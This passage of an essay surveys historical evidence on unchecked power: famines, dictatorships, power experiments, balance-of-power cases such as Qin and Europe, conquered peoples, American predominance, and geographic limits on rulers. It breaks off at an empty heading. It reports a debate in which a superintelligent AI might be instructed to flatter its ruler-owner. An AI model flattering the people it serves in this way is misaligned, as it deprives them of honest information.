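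In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), the famine scholar Alex de Waal compares famines since 1900 with scores for freedom of expression. He finds that the deadliest famines mostly occurred where expression was restricted. Among the countries he discusses individually, those with relatively free expression also had famines, but all except one of these famines killed fewer than 100,000 people. The exception was the 1988 famine in southern Sudan, which struck a minority that the country's parliamentary government was fighting. Most of the other exceptions in the full dataset involved a targeted minority or a state too weak to act.

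Another World Peace Foundation analysis covers 22 famines and severe food crises in Africa since independence. Thirteen occurred in closed autocracies, eight in autocracies with unfree elections, one in an electoral democracy and none in liberal democracies. These figures are not decisive, because Africa has had far more years of autocracy than of democracy. If democracies made up a tenth of those years, we would expect about two of the 22 cases to occur in democracies by chance, close to the one that did. War also makes it harder to isolate the effect of the type of government, since 17 of the 22 took place during conflicts.

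Sen's rule has exceptions, but there is good evidence for a weaker version. Very large famines have happened mostly where people could not publicly criticise the government, and elections do less for groups whose votes or lives count for little. This partly supports the statistical reading of the claim about unchecked power, at least for famines.

Political scientists distinguish personal dictatorships, in which one individual controls appointments, policy and the security forces, from those in which a party or a group of officers can restrain the leader. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz assembled data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Their *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014) found that personal dictatorships were more likely than party-based ones to end in violence and less likely to give way to democracy. Their *How Dictatorships Work* (2018)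 also measured how personal each regime was from year to year, using signs such as whether the leader controlled army promotions or had created an armed force loyal to himself.

Jessica Weeks (2012) found in *Strongmen and Straw Men* that civilian-led dictatorships whose leaders had to answer to a party elite were no more likely than democracies to start international conflicts. Personal dictators and military juntas were more likely to. None of these dictatorships had effective elections, so voting can't explain the differences among them. But the comparison can't rule out that ambitious, violent men are better at escaping their colleagues' control in the first place.

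Personal dictators also more often face prison, exile or death when they lose office. Rulers with few checks at home have therefore usually had a lot to fear from losing office, so it is hard to separate the effects of weak checks from the effects of fear in the historical data.

### Does power do the damage, or fear of losing it?

In 2026, Vladimir Slepnev, who writes online as cousin_it, and Seth Herd debated how risky it would be if a powerful AI obeyed one person or a few people. Much of the disagreement was about character. Slepnev thinks history already shows what happens when subjects are powerless. His best evidence is King Leopold II of Belgium, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly during the same years. Since the same man did both, the difference must lie in the situation, and Slepnev attributes it to how much power each group of subjects had.

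Comparing Leopold's rule in Belgium and the Congo holds his character fixed, but more than his power differed between the two. He made money from rubber only in the Congo, and racism made it easier for him and other Europeans to disregard African lives.

Slepnev also considers the objection that a ruler who doesn't need his subjects' labour has no reason to exploit them. He replies that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour either, and their fate was no better. A ruler who means well could still force his religion or ideology on everyone. Because rulers like advisers who agree with them, Slepnev expects them to want an agreeable AI too. Such an AI would leave them free to drift into a private world where other people seem less important.

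Herd believes that most people wish others more good than harm, and that past rulers behaved badly largely because of their circumstances. They feared that a rival would kill them and their families, and they competed for wealth they could get only by exploiting their subjects. Their officials also lied to them. Herd cites a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals to meet the target that he crippled production for years. Herd thinks famines caused by bad management have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has.

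Herd then imagines a ruler with a loyal superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such a ruler would have no rivals to fear, would get honest answers on request, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd therefore argues that secure power "probably purifies", and that a moderately kind person would become kinder over decades or centuries of holding it. He puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1% to 10%, but would still prefer that nobody build such an AI until people understand the technology better. No past ruler has been in this position, so Herd treats history as only indirect evidence.

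Herd's explanations fit some of the four catastrophes better than others. Leopold's main motive was plainly money, but his throne in Belgium was safe and he was already very rich. He spent much of his profit from the Congo on grand buildings. If great wealth did not satisfy him, we need a reason to think much greater wealth would satisfy the next ruler.

Fear explains more of Stalin's terror. Yet by 1937 he had no organised rival left, and he kept seeing plots. A ruler's fear may not match the danger he faces, so removing the danger might not make him feel safe.

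By punishing Peng for telling him the truth, Mao helped create the bad information that made China's famine worse. Herd's answer to this kind of worry is that a superintelligence would flatter its owner only if asked, and that the owner would remember asking. He thinks few people with the drive to seize power would choose to blind themselves like this. But he concedes that leaders tend to avoid people who raise painful questions, which is close to what Mao did to Peng, and that they might tell an AI to be sycophantic for the same reason.

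Insecurity and poor information explain the Khmer Rouge least well. They were certainly paranoid, but they also had a vision of a purified farming society and were willing to let people die for it. Security and better information might have led them to drop that vision, or might have helped them carry it out.

Herd's longest historical example is late Russian serfdom. He finds that nobles were mostly selfish rather than sadistic, and that some of the worst abuses came from nobles facing financial ruin. He says his knowledge of the period comes entirely from asking AI models, so the example adds little to his case. It also shows that a selfish ruler can do enormous harm without enjoying it, so the distinction might offer little comfort.

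### Experiments on power

Experiments can give people power without giving them a dictator's enemies, so they might separate the two explanations. The most famous, Philip Zimbardo's 1971 prison experiment at Stanford, is a poor guide. Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners, and stopped after six days because the guards had become abusive. But the organisers had coached the guards to be harsh, as Thibault Le Texier (2019) documented in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study with the BBC without such coaching, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

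Much of the later research used mild manipulations, such as asking people to remember a time when they had power. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Adam Galinsky and colleagues, 2006) asked participants to draw an E on their own foreheads. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. *Many Labs 3* (2016) repeated a different experiment from that paper with students at about twenty universities and did not find the original effect. A 2010 study of "power posing" with 42 people reported that expansive postures changed hormone levels and made people take more risks, but Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tested 200 people and found only that the poses made them feel more powerful.

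Experiments with real money come closer to the question. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let some participants divide payments between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing an option that shrank the group's total. In a first study of 478 people, leaders did this more often when they had more followers or a wider choice of options. In a second study of 240, honest people behaved better than others at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Because these leaders had no rivals and nobody could depose them, the results pose a problem for Herd, although a laboratory session is weak evidence of what someone would do after a century.

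Other experiments seem to support, on a small scale, Herd's claim that threatened rulers are the dangerous ones. *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (Fast and Chen, 2009) found that people with power became more aggressive when they felt incompetent, and that the effect vanished when the researchers boosted their sense of self-worth. But these studies come from the same period and used some of the same methods as the work that failed to replicate, so they are weak evidence until others have repeated them on a larger scale.

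There is even less evidence on how leaders change over time. Jones and Olken found that a leader's time in office did not predict how growth changed after the leader's death. If power steadily corrupted or improved leaders, we might expect to see a link between the two. But growth is a crude measure of character, and the sample was small.

Herd's prediction depends on moral growth, and one reply is that comfort need not produce any. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and a ruler who can have any pleasure on request may never reach that point. Few of us would expect a three-year-old with unlimited power, who met difficulties only on request, to grow into a wise adult. A ruler might also make some other strange wish before any moral growth happens, such as altering his mind so that he has no interest in reconsidering. And people who are safe and well off still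 worry about what others think of them, so a secure ruler might still want to control opinion.

Herd replied that he had claimed only that improvement was likely, and he accepts that a bad period might come first. Even a short one could be catastrophic. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years, and about a fifth of the population died in that time.

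## Have rivals kept power in check between societies?

The Khmer Rouge fell because a neighbouring state was stronger. Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will generally restrain each other in this way, and that if one threatens to dominate the rest, the others will stop it. This has sometimes happened, most famously in Europe, but in several other regions groups of independent states ended up under a single empire. Even where rivalry kept states independent, it led to a great many deaths.

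### Why states join forces, and why they often fail to

A balance of power exists when no state is strong enough to dominate all the others. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who gave balance-of-power theory its best-known modern form, argued that states can create a balance without meaning to. No higher authority protects them, so each looks after its own survival, and a state that grows too strong frightens the rest into opposing it. They can ally against it, or enlarge their own armies and copy whatever made it strong. A would-be conqueror either expects this opposition and holds back, or goes ahead and loses.

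Each threatened state would rather have others do the fighting. If five states together could stop a sixth, each does best by staying home while the other four fight. If they all reason this way, no alliance forms. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, add that states often can't tell who the main threat is. Several powers may be growing at once, so an alliance that defeats one can clear the way for another.

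Some states join the strongest power instead of opposing it, which political scientists call bandwagoning. A weak neighbour may do so to get milder terms. Others want a share of the spoils, as Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) argues. A local conquest provokes resistance and goes no further if states usually oppose the strongest power, but if they usually join it, each conquest attracts new allies and makes the next one easier.

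Kaufman and his co-editors cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who argued that the European balance of power survived because new powers on the edge of the system, notably Russia and the United States, kept joining it. A balance that covered the whole earth would have no outside powers left to join it.

### Testing the theory outside Europe

Most of the evidence for balance of power theory came from modern Europe, so nine researchers looked elsewhere. Their paper, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), reported eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years. The companion book, edited by Kaufman and others, includes Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas and early modern East Asia.

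In the book's classification of these cases, a state has hegemony over another if it effectively controls the other's foreign policy, and a system counts as mainly hierarchical once one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. An alliance counts as balancing only if it aims to check a state that might dominate the whole system. The researchers looked at both outcomes and behaviour, since states might try hard to balance and still lose.

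*The Balance of Power in World History* found that hegemony formed repeatedly, and that balancing did little to explain the cases in which it didn't. The book gives more weight to factors such as whether a conqueror could administer what it had taken and whether new states kept entering the system. It also counts how many decades systems spent under each distribution of power. According to one reader's blog summary, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), the book concludes that balancing played a role only about half the time.

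The eight cases are well-known ancient systems, not a random sample, and may include too many conquests because great empires leave more records than minor states that hold each other off. Hegemony in this test also falls well short of a world without rivals, since the Roman Empire counts as dominating its system even though it had independent neighbours.

Later work supports a narrower version of the theory. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined the last five centuries and found that states often allied against a leading land power in Europe. They were much less likely to ally against the leading sea power, and more often allied with it, apparently because sea powers wanted markets more than their neighbours' territory. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books and concluded that balance is not the normal condition of international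 politics, though a weak form of the theory might survive.

### How Qin defeated six rivals

In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Victoria Tin-bor Hui (2004) compares the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BCE with the European states of 1495 to 1815 and asks why only the Chinese ones ended in a universal empire. For about three centuries, the Chinese states behaved much as Waltz would expect. Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each grew powerful and was then checked by an alliance, a neighbour or its own overexpansion.

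Qin was a weak state on the western edge. Between 656 and 357 BCE it started only 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. From 356 BCE its rulers replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit, registered every household, gave land to the men, taxed away almost everything above subsistence and conscripted soldiers. Over the next 136 years Qin started 51 of 95 such wars and won 47 of the 51.

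Qin's victims formed alliances in response to only eight of these wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three won, but not decisively. The other six states were distracted by fighting each other, which they did in 27 of the 95 wars. They also recognised the danger late. For decades Qi looked at least as threatening as Qin, and in 284 BCE an alliance crushed Qi, removing one of the states best able to resist Qin. By then Qin was plainly the main threat, yet five years later Zhao agreed to a peace that left Qin free to attack Chu.

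Qin also used bribery and deceit to break up alliances against it. In 312 BCE it promised Chu 600 *li* of territory for abandoning its alliance with Qi, then handed over only six. The furious king of Chu attacked Qin without Qi's help and lost. In 247 BCE an alliance under a single general from Wei drove Qin's army back. Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, the king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. These stories may have been embellished, but Qin certainly conquered the six states, one at a time, between 230 and 221 BCE.

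The American Interest's *How China Was Ruled* (2008) recalls that the philosopher Mencius expected China to be unified by a man with no inclination to kill. Instead, it was unified by Qin, which killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that its rivals could not recover. The system of rival states did not return when Qin's dynasty collapsed in 206 BCE. The Han dynasty then rebuilt the empire using the administration that Qin had left.

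Hui thinks Europe escaped conquest by a single power partly because its would-be conquerors were badly organised. French and Habsburg kings paid for their wars by hiring mercenaries, borrowing and selling public offices. These methods gave them large armies quickly but kept them close to bankruptcy and unable to hold much of what they won. Revolutionary France introduced conscription and direct rule, and by 1810 Napoleon was close to putting Europe on the Chinese path. If Hui is right, rivals limit power less as governments become more competent.

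### Did division restrain rulers at home?

Gibbon thought that rivalry between states restrained tyrants, because their victims could cross a border. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel compares how much of each region's population lived under its largest state. By his estimates, Rome at its height ruled about four in five Europeans, while the largest later states usually ruled about a fifth. In China, one empire has ruled most people for much of the past two thousand years.

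Scheidel then goes through the moments when someone might have reunited Europe, from Justinian's wars in the sixth century to Napoleon's, and concludes each time that history would have had to change a great deal for them to succeed. In his account, lasting division forced European rulers to bargain with nobles, cities, churches and parliaments for money, and let dissenters and inventors who had offended one ruler find another. He treats division as necessary but not sufficient for Europe's later growth and freedom.

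Counterfactuals of this kind depend heavily on the historian's judgement. Europe's political division also produced very different governments. England and the Dutch Republic had strong representative bodies, while autocrats ruled Prussia and Russia, which fought in the same wars. India was also divided for long periods but didn't follow Europe's path. An open border mainly helps people who can reach it. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in 1685, well over 100,000 French Protestants escaped abroad, but most stayed and had to convert, at least outwardly.

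*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Mark Koyama and colleagues, uses a simulation to help explain why Europe stayed divided. The simulation splits the land into small hexagonal cells, each beginning as an independent state. States fight their neighbours, richer farmland makes them stronger, and mountains, seas and harsh climates make conquest harder. In the simulation, China tended to unite and Europe tended to stay divided. Terrain alone was enough to produce this difference, but so was the location of good farmland, because northern China has a large productive core from which one state can expand. The model fits Africa and the Americas less well. It also leaves out parliaments and subjects, so it doesn't show how rulers behaved at home.

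Chiu Yu Ko, Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, stress invasion instead. China faced one severe threat, from the nomads of the northern steppe, and a single state could best organise the defence. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions, which no single capital could easily meet. They tested the idea with historical data on China and found that more nomadic attacks went with fewer states. The theory explains China's later unity better than it explains Qin's original conquest, since the first great steppe confederation formed only about a decade after that conquest.

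Their results challenge the view that rivals protect subjects. In their model, a unified China could tax its people more lightly than Europe's rulers could, because it did not have to keep up with competing armies. Its population therefore grew faster in peacetime, though a successful invasion did more damage. Qin's history also challenges that view, because Qin taxed heavily to compete for survival. One estimate that Hui cites puts its taxes at nearly two-thirds of a peasant household's output.

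Rivalry between states can also give their subjects bargaining power. According to the Kroc Institute's profile of Victoria Tin-bor Hui, her 2005 book argues that basic citizenship rights appeared much earlier in China than in Europe. Rulers of the warring Chinese states needed peasants to fight for them, and offered land and legal protection in return. Once Qin had no rivals left, it had less reason to keep its side of the bargain. So the effect of rivalry on a ruler seems to depend on whether he can take soldiers and money by force or has to bargain for them.

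### What division cost

Division may have given Europeans some freedom, but it also led to many wars. The political scientist Jack Levy counted 119 wars involving at least one great power between 1495 and 1975. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed millions, and some parts of Germany lost more than half their people. The two world wars killed more than 70 million by most estimates, although much of the second was fought in Asia.

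In ancient China, wars involving great powers became more frequent as the contest among states neared its end, rising from about 0.54 per year before 356 BCE to 0.70 afterwards, based on Hui's counts. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a military history blog series, describes the arms race among such states as a "Red Queen effect", after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

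To judge how deadly division between rival states is, we have to compare its wars with those that happen under unity. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864 took place mostly inside a single Chinese empire and probably killed at least 20 million people. An empire can prevent wars between its provinces for generations and then lose a large part of its population when it breaks down. Division therefore doesn't clearly cause more deaths than unity in the long run. Counting wars isn't enough to compare them, because one civil war may kill more people than dozens of border wars.

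Hui notes that European states fought colonial peoples with ruthless methods that they rarely used on each other. Centuries of war in Europe had given these states weapons that many colonial peoples could not match.

### Carthage, Tasmania and the Chatham Islands

By 149 BCE Carthage was no longer a serious rival to Rome. It had surrendered most of its fleet half a century earlier and could not legally wage war without Roman permission. When it fought its neighbour Numidia anyway, Rome sent an army. After the Carthaginians had handed over 300 children as hostages and then their weapons, the consuls ordered them to abandon the city and settle at least ten miles from the sea. They refused and held out for three years. The Romans destroyed the city in 146 BCE and, according to the historian Appian, enslaved about 50,000 survivors.

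No outside power was willing and able to save Carthage. Rome had already broken Macedon, Numidia was a Roman ally, and the nearby city of Utica had gone over to Rome before the siege began. Yet some Romans had wanted Carthage to survive for Rome's sake. Plutarch reports that the senator Scipio Nasica thought fear of Carthage kept the Roman people disciplined. Sallust later blamed Rome's internal conflicts on the loss of that fear, although growing inequality and the strains of governing an empire are other possible causes.

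The Aboriginal Tasmanians had been isolated from mainland Australia for roughly 10,000 years when the British settled the island in 1803. They numbered perhaps 5,000, though estimates vary widely. Settlers took their hunting grounds, violence escalated in the 1820s, and in 1830 the governor sent about 2,000 men across the island in a line to drive the Aboriginal Tasmanians out of the settled districts. By the mid-1830s only a few hundred were left. The colonial government exiled about 200 to Flinders Island, where disease killed most of them. In 1847, 47 were still alive there. Aboriginal Tasmanians survive today, many descended from women who had lived with sealers in the Bass Strait.

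Britain had a parliament, courts and an official policy of protecting the Tasmanians. In 1830 the colonial secretary warned that their extinction would leave an "indelible stain" on the British government. But London was months away by ship, the settlers had influence in the colony, and the Tasmanians had no ally who could enforce the policy.

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, are among the closest real examples of Schmookler's peaceful tribe. Their ancestral law forbade killing, and they had no neighbours to fear. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived on a European ship with guns, clubs and axes. The Moriori, who numbered about 1,700, held a council and decided to keep their law. The invaders killed around 300 of them and enslaved the rest. Only 101 remained in 1862, although their descendants survive today. Britain had annexed the islands in 1842 but let the enslavement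 continue for about twenty more years.

The newcomers had themselves been under pressure from better-armed tribes in New Zealand, so rivalry in one place helped cause the conquest in another. Rivals protect people who can fight back or who have a strong ally, but they can make everyone else a target.

In all three cases, the stronger side wanted to take land or permanently remove a threat, and it needed little or no cooperation from the other side. Many conquerors have settled for tribute instead, as Rome itself often did. The three disasters were also local, and they show how badly an unprotected people can fare but not how often this happens.

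### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Within weeks of its first test, it dropped two on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The bombs killed between about 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Afterwards, American leaders neither attacked the Soviet Union nor used the threat of attack to stop it from building a bomb, and this restraint needs explaining.

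One explanation is that the United States couldn't have won easily. It had about 9 nuclear weapons in 1946 and 13 in 1947, few of them ready for use, then about 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. On this evidence, the nuclear monopoly never came close to giving the United States unchecked power.

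But a small arsenal can't fully explain why the United States held back. By 1953 it had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many, yet the United States neither attacked the Soviet Union nor used nuclear weapons in the Korean War. If scarcity had been the only restraint, we might have expected more willingness to strike as the stockpile grew. Soviet retaliation had become possible by then, though mostly against America's allies, so fear of it could have replaced scarcity as the reason for restraint.

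Domestic institutions may also have restrained the United States after 1945. Voters wanted their soldiers home, Congress controlled the budget, and a civilian commission held the bombs. These made a war of choice harder to start, but they would not necessarily have protected foreigners if the war had been popular. Rome had elections when it destroyed Carthage, and Britain had a parliament when its settlers dispossessed the Tasmanians.

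Some officials found the idea of a surprise attack abhorrent, which suggests that values helped restrain the United States. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, said that such an attack would be "repugnant to many Americans", but also argued that it would probably fail to make Moscow give in. Nobody can say which reason would have been enough alone. Testing that would require a leader with a large arsenal, a helpless enemy and something to gain, and the United States was never in quite that position. The later taboo against using nuclear weapons grew partly out of these years.

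### American predominance after 1991

When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the United States became far stronger than any other country. In the 2000s it accounted for more than a third of the world's military spending. Waltz expected other states to balance against it, but for a long time they mostly didn't. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in their book *World Out of Balance* that balancing had become too expensive. Erik Voeten (2011), in a symposium on the book, agreed that there was little sign of powerful states trying to overthrow the American-led system.

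The United States did not use this position to annex its neighbours or demand tribute from Europe. People who think concentrated power brings peace often point to the years from 1990 to 2015. They argue that weak states submit or lose quickly, while evenly matched ones fight long wars. Wars between states were rare in those years, and no two great powers fought each other.

The period looks peaceful if one counts only wars between great powers, but several civilian populations suffered badly. The Rwandan genocide of 1994 killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days. A war between Ethiopia and Eritrea killed tens of thousands of soldiers from 1998 to 2000. The International Rescue Committee estimated that war in the Congo caused 5.4 million excess deaths between 1998 and 2007, most of them from disease and hunger, though critics think the true number was much lower. Syria's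 civil war began in 2011.

It wasn't especially peaceful for the United States either. Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that a country which tries to preserve this kind of lead will go to war frequently. By his count in an earlier article, the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended. The 2003 invasion of Iraq led to years of fighting in which more than 100,000 civilians were killed, most of them by other Iraqis. Domestic institutions did not prevent the war, which Congress had authorised.

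The United States' choice of opponents suggests that ordinary limits on its power still mattered. It attacked Iraq, Serbia, Afghanistan and Libya, none of which had nuclear weapons, and avoided war with Russia and China, which did. But fear of retaliation can't explain why it had no wish to attack Canada or Mexico, since attacking either would have been much less risky than attacking Iraq. Trade made both countries more useful as partners than as conquests, and most Americans would have thought an invasion outrageous.

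American predominance cannot explain all of the peace among great powers, which began in 1945, when the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals. Nuclear deterrence and the declining profits of conquest may each have contributed. If the dominant country's values also helped keep the peace, then the peace depended partly on those values lasting, since a different government could have used the same power differently.

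Scholars disagree on whether this predominance still exists. Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the world was neither bipolar nor multipolar. *The End of the American Era*, a reply to them, accepts that the United States is still the most powerful country but argues that, by their own measures of power, it is no longer in a class of its own.

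## Have distance, terrain and disease limited rulers?

For most of history, a ruler could be stronger than everyone nearby and still have little control over people a few weeks' march away. His orders arrived late and his armies ran out of food. Mountains and forests gave people places to hide, and in much of the tropics disease killed foreign soldiers faster than any enemy did. These limits could protect even people who had no army or ally, but they sometimes helped the strong instead.

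### How distance weakens power

A sixteenth-century king who wrote from Spain to Mexico might wait most of a year for a reply, so he had to rely on the judgement and honesty of people he couldn't supervise. Spanish officials in the Americas could use the formula "I obey but do not comply" to suspend a royal order they thought unjust or badly informed while they wrote back to the king.

Armies were even harder to send than letters, because the animals that carried food overland also had to eat. Suppose a packhorse carries 100 kilograms of grain and eats 5 kilograms a day. After ten days it has 50 kilograms left, just enough to feed it on the way home, so it can deliver nothing. Armies could use ships, graze their animals or rob people along the route, but these methods restricted where and when they could go. Napoleon invaded Russia in June 1812 with a main force of more than 400,000 men and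 reached Moscow in September with about 100,000. Before the winter retreat began, he had lost most of the others to hunger, typhus, desertion and battle, or left them to guard the route.

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding made a simple model of how distance weakens a state's military power. *The furthest the weakest* (2018), published by Logistics in War, explains that he treated a state's military strength as depending on the cost of moving it to where it is needed. He called the rate at which strength falls with distance the loss-of-strength gradient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large state has a strength of 100 at home and loses 5 points for every 100 kilometres its army travels. A small state 1,000 kilometres away has a strength of 60. The large state's army arrives with a strength of 50 and loses. If better roads halve the loss along the way,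 it arrives with 75 and wins. Better transport can therefore end a country's independence even if its enemy is no stronger at home.

How much force a ruler can use far from home depends on the route and the army as well as the distance. Mongol horses could graze along the way, which helped Mongol armies cross the steppe as far as Hungary in 1241. Moving troops and grain was cheaper by sea than overland.

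Distance also limits rulers who want to stop abuses. In 1542 Charles V of Spain issued the New Laws, which banned the enslavement of Native Americans and would have phased out the grants that entitled settlers to their labour and tribute. Settlers in Peru rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro, and in 1546 they killed the viceroy who had come to enforce the laws. By then Charles had withdrawn the laws' ban on inheriting the grants. Officials in Mexico also suspended the most contested parts. The settlers had successfully resisted a distant ruler, and Native Americans lost protections as a result.

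### Places to run

Rulers also find it hard to tax people who can leave. In *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro (1970) used this to explain why states formed in some farming regions and not others. Villages in the Amazon basin were usually at least 10 or 15 miles apart and had plenty of forest to farm. They fought for revenge, prestige and women. A defeated village could move elsewhere in the forest and live about as well as before, so war scattered people instead of bringing them under one ruler.

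Farmers on the coast of Peru lived in about 78 short, narrow valleys between the mountains and the sea, with desert on either side. Once they had filled the good land, villages began fighting over it, and the losers had nowhere to go. A defeated village that was allowed to stay had to pay tribute, which meant growing more food than before. Repeated conquest turned villages into chiefdoms and chiefdoms into kingdoms, and the Incas eventually took all of Peru. Carneiro thought the same process explained early states in Egypt, Mesopotamia, the Indus valley and the Valley of Mexico.

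He admitted that he had inferred his account of Peru. Later comparisons across cultures suggest that independent villages rarely fought wars of conquest, which casts doubt on the first step. Archaeologists have also found large settlements in parts of the Amazon, so epidemics that followed the arrival of Europeans may have emptied some of the forest that later visitors saw.

Other researchers have kept the idea that rulers gain power when people have nowhere better to go. *Pharaoh's Cage* models ancient Egypt, where the land along the Nile was much more productive than the land around it. The model predicts that the elite could impose more tax without causing unrest when this gap was wider. *The Origins of States*, a blog essay, discusses research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François that links early states to rich land with poor alternatives nearby. The essay objects that their account,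 which contrasts coordination with compulsion, omits the people whom early states captured and enslaved. Those people could not leave, whatever the landscape was like.

The political scientist James Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) is a history of people who escaped rulers in the uplands that run from Vietnam to northeastern India, home to about 100 million people. Valley kingdoms there depended on rice fields near the capital, and their armies struggled in the mountains, especially during the monsoon. Scott argued that many hill peoples descended from people who had fled the valleys to escape taxes, forced labour, conscription, war and disease. He thought they lived in small, scattered groups, moved their fields often and grew root crops to keep states away, and that some may even have given up writing for the same reason.

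The historian Victor Lieberman replied in 2010 that the Burmese records offer little evidence of mass flight into the hills. He also pointed to Borneo, where people in the interior lived similarly with no powerful lowland state to escape. Their way of life might simply have suited the land. Even if Lieberman is right, valley kings still had trouble ruling hill peoples. The hills weren't a refuge for everyone, because some hill groups raided their neighbours and sold the captives to the valley kingdoms that others were fleeing.

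### Food that rulers can take

Farmers who stay put can still make themselves hard to tax by growing crops like cassava. They can leave it in the ground until they need it, and it rots soon after harvest, so tax collectors find little worth taking. Grain ripens all at once and has to be stored, which makes it easy to seize and carry to a distant court. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that this difference explains early hierarchy better than the traditional view, in which productive farming created a surplus that supported rulers. In their account, extra food would mainly have led to population growth, and elites created the surplus by taking grain.

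To test this, the economists used a database of more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies that rates political organisation on a five-level scale, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Rulers might influence what people plant, so they relied on the part of crop choice they could predict from climate. They estimated that growing mainly cereals raised a society by a little more than one level, for example from a tribe to a small chiefdom. General land productivity had no clear effect once they took cereals into account.

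Most of those societies were described in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, long after the first states formed, so the economists also looked further back. They divided the Old World into a grid and compared the squares by which wild ancestors of crops could grow there. Cities founded before 400 CE were present in 21% of the squares where only the ancestors of cereals were available, compared with 1.3% of all other squares. The economists also studied the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1500, using 151 present-day countries. Hierarchy grew more where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals over roots. Colonisation happened at the same time, but when they excluded the periods in which countries were colonies, the effect remained, though it was about a third smaller.

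Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) replicated the study in a paper also titled *The Origin of the State*. They reproduced the main results from the database of pre-industrial societies but found them fragile. When they capped the most extreme 3% of values for the advantage of cereals, the estimated effect fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. Among farming societies, those that depended more on agriculture had more hierarchy whether they grew cereals or roots. The replication did not test the evidence from ancient cities or from the exchange of crops.

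Opie and Atkinson found a similar pattern with a different method. In *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, they describe using a family tree of the world's languages to estimate the order in which societies acquired farming, taxes and states. Grain farming tended to come before states, while irrigation and fertiliser were as likely to follow states as to precede them. In the academic version, *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation* (2025), they caution that their assumptions and some small samples limit what they can conclude about causes.

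There is therefore reasonable evidence that grain helped states form, but it is unclear how much. Farmers were not necessarily better off without rulers, because stored grain also attracts bandits. In the formal model by Mayshar and colleagues, farmers do better under a selfish elite that keeps bandits away than with no protection.

### Railways, telegraphs and aircraft

Scott thought his history of escape stopped applying around 1950, because states had acquired what he called "distance-demolishing technologies". Canada's dealings with the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent on the western plains, show how quickly such a change could happen. When the Métis leader Louis Riel set up a provisional government at Red River in 1869, Canada could not easily send troops through the winter, so it negotiated and promised the Métis land and language rights. The soldiers it sent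 the next spring took about three months to arrive. When Riel led another uprising in 1885, the first troops from the east reached Winnipeg in less than two weeks on the almost finished Canadian Pacific Railway. The army defeated the Métis in May, and the government hanged Riel in November. Canada had much less need to negotiate this time, though it had also grown stronger in other ways.

The telegraph let governments act on news before their opponents heard it. In May 1857, Indian soldiers rebelled against their British officers and took Delhi. British officers in the Punjab learned of this by telegram and disarmed Indian regiments at Lahore two days after Delhi fell.

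Aircraft let governments attack places their soldiers struggled to reach. Mohammed Abdullah Hassan had fought the British from the interior of Somaliland for about twenty years. In early 1920, twelve British aircraft bombed his forts while troops advanced on the ground, and his state collapsed within weeks. Britain then relied heavily on aircraft to control Iraq, where it bombed villages that rebelled and some that refused to pay taxes.

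By 1965 Boulding himself believed that cheaper transport and longer-range weapons had greatly reduced the importance of distance. Military Wiki summarises the reply that such reductions are temporary, and that air power has not permanently replaced ground forces based near the fighting. Governing a distant place still requires people there, even though attacking one has become much easier. American aircraft could reach any valley in Afghanistan, for example, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021 after twenty years of war.

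### Fever as a barrier to conquest

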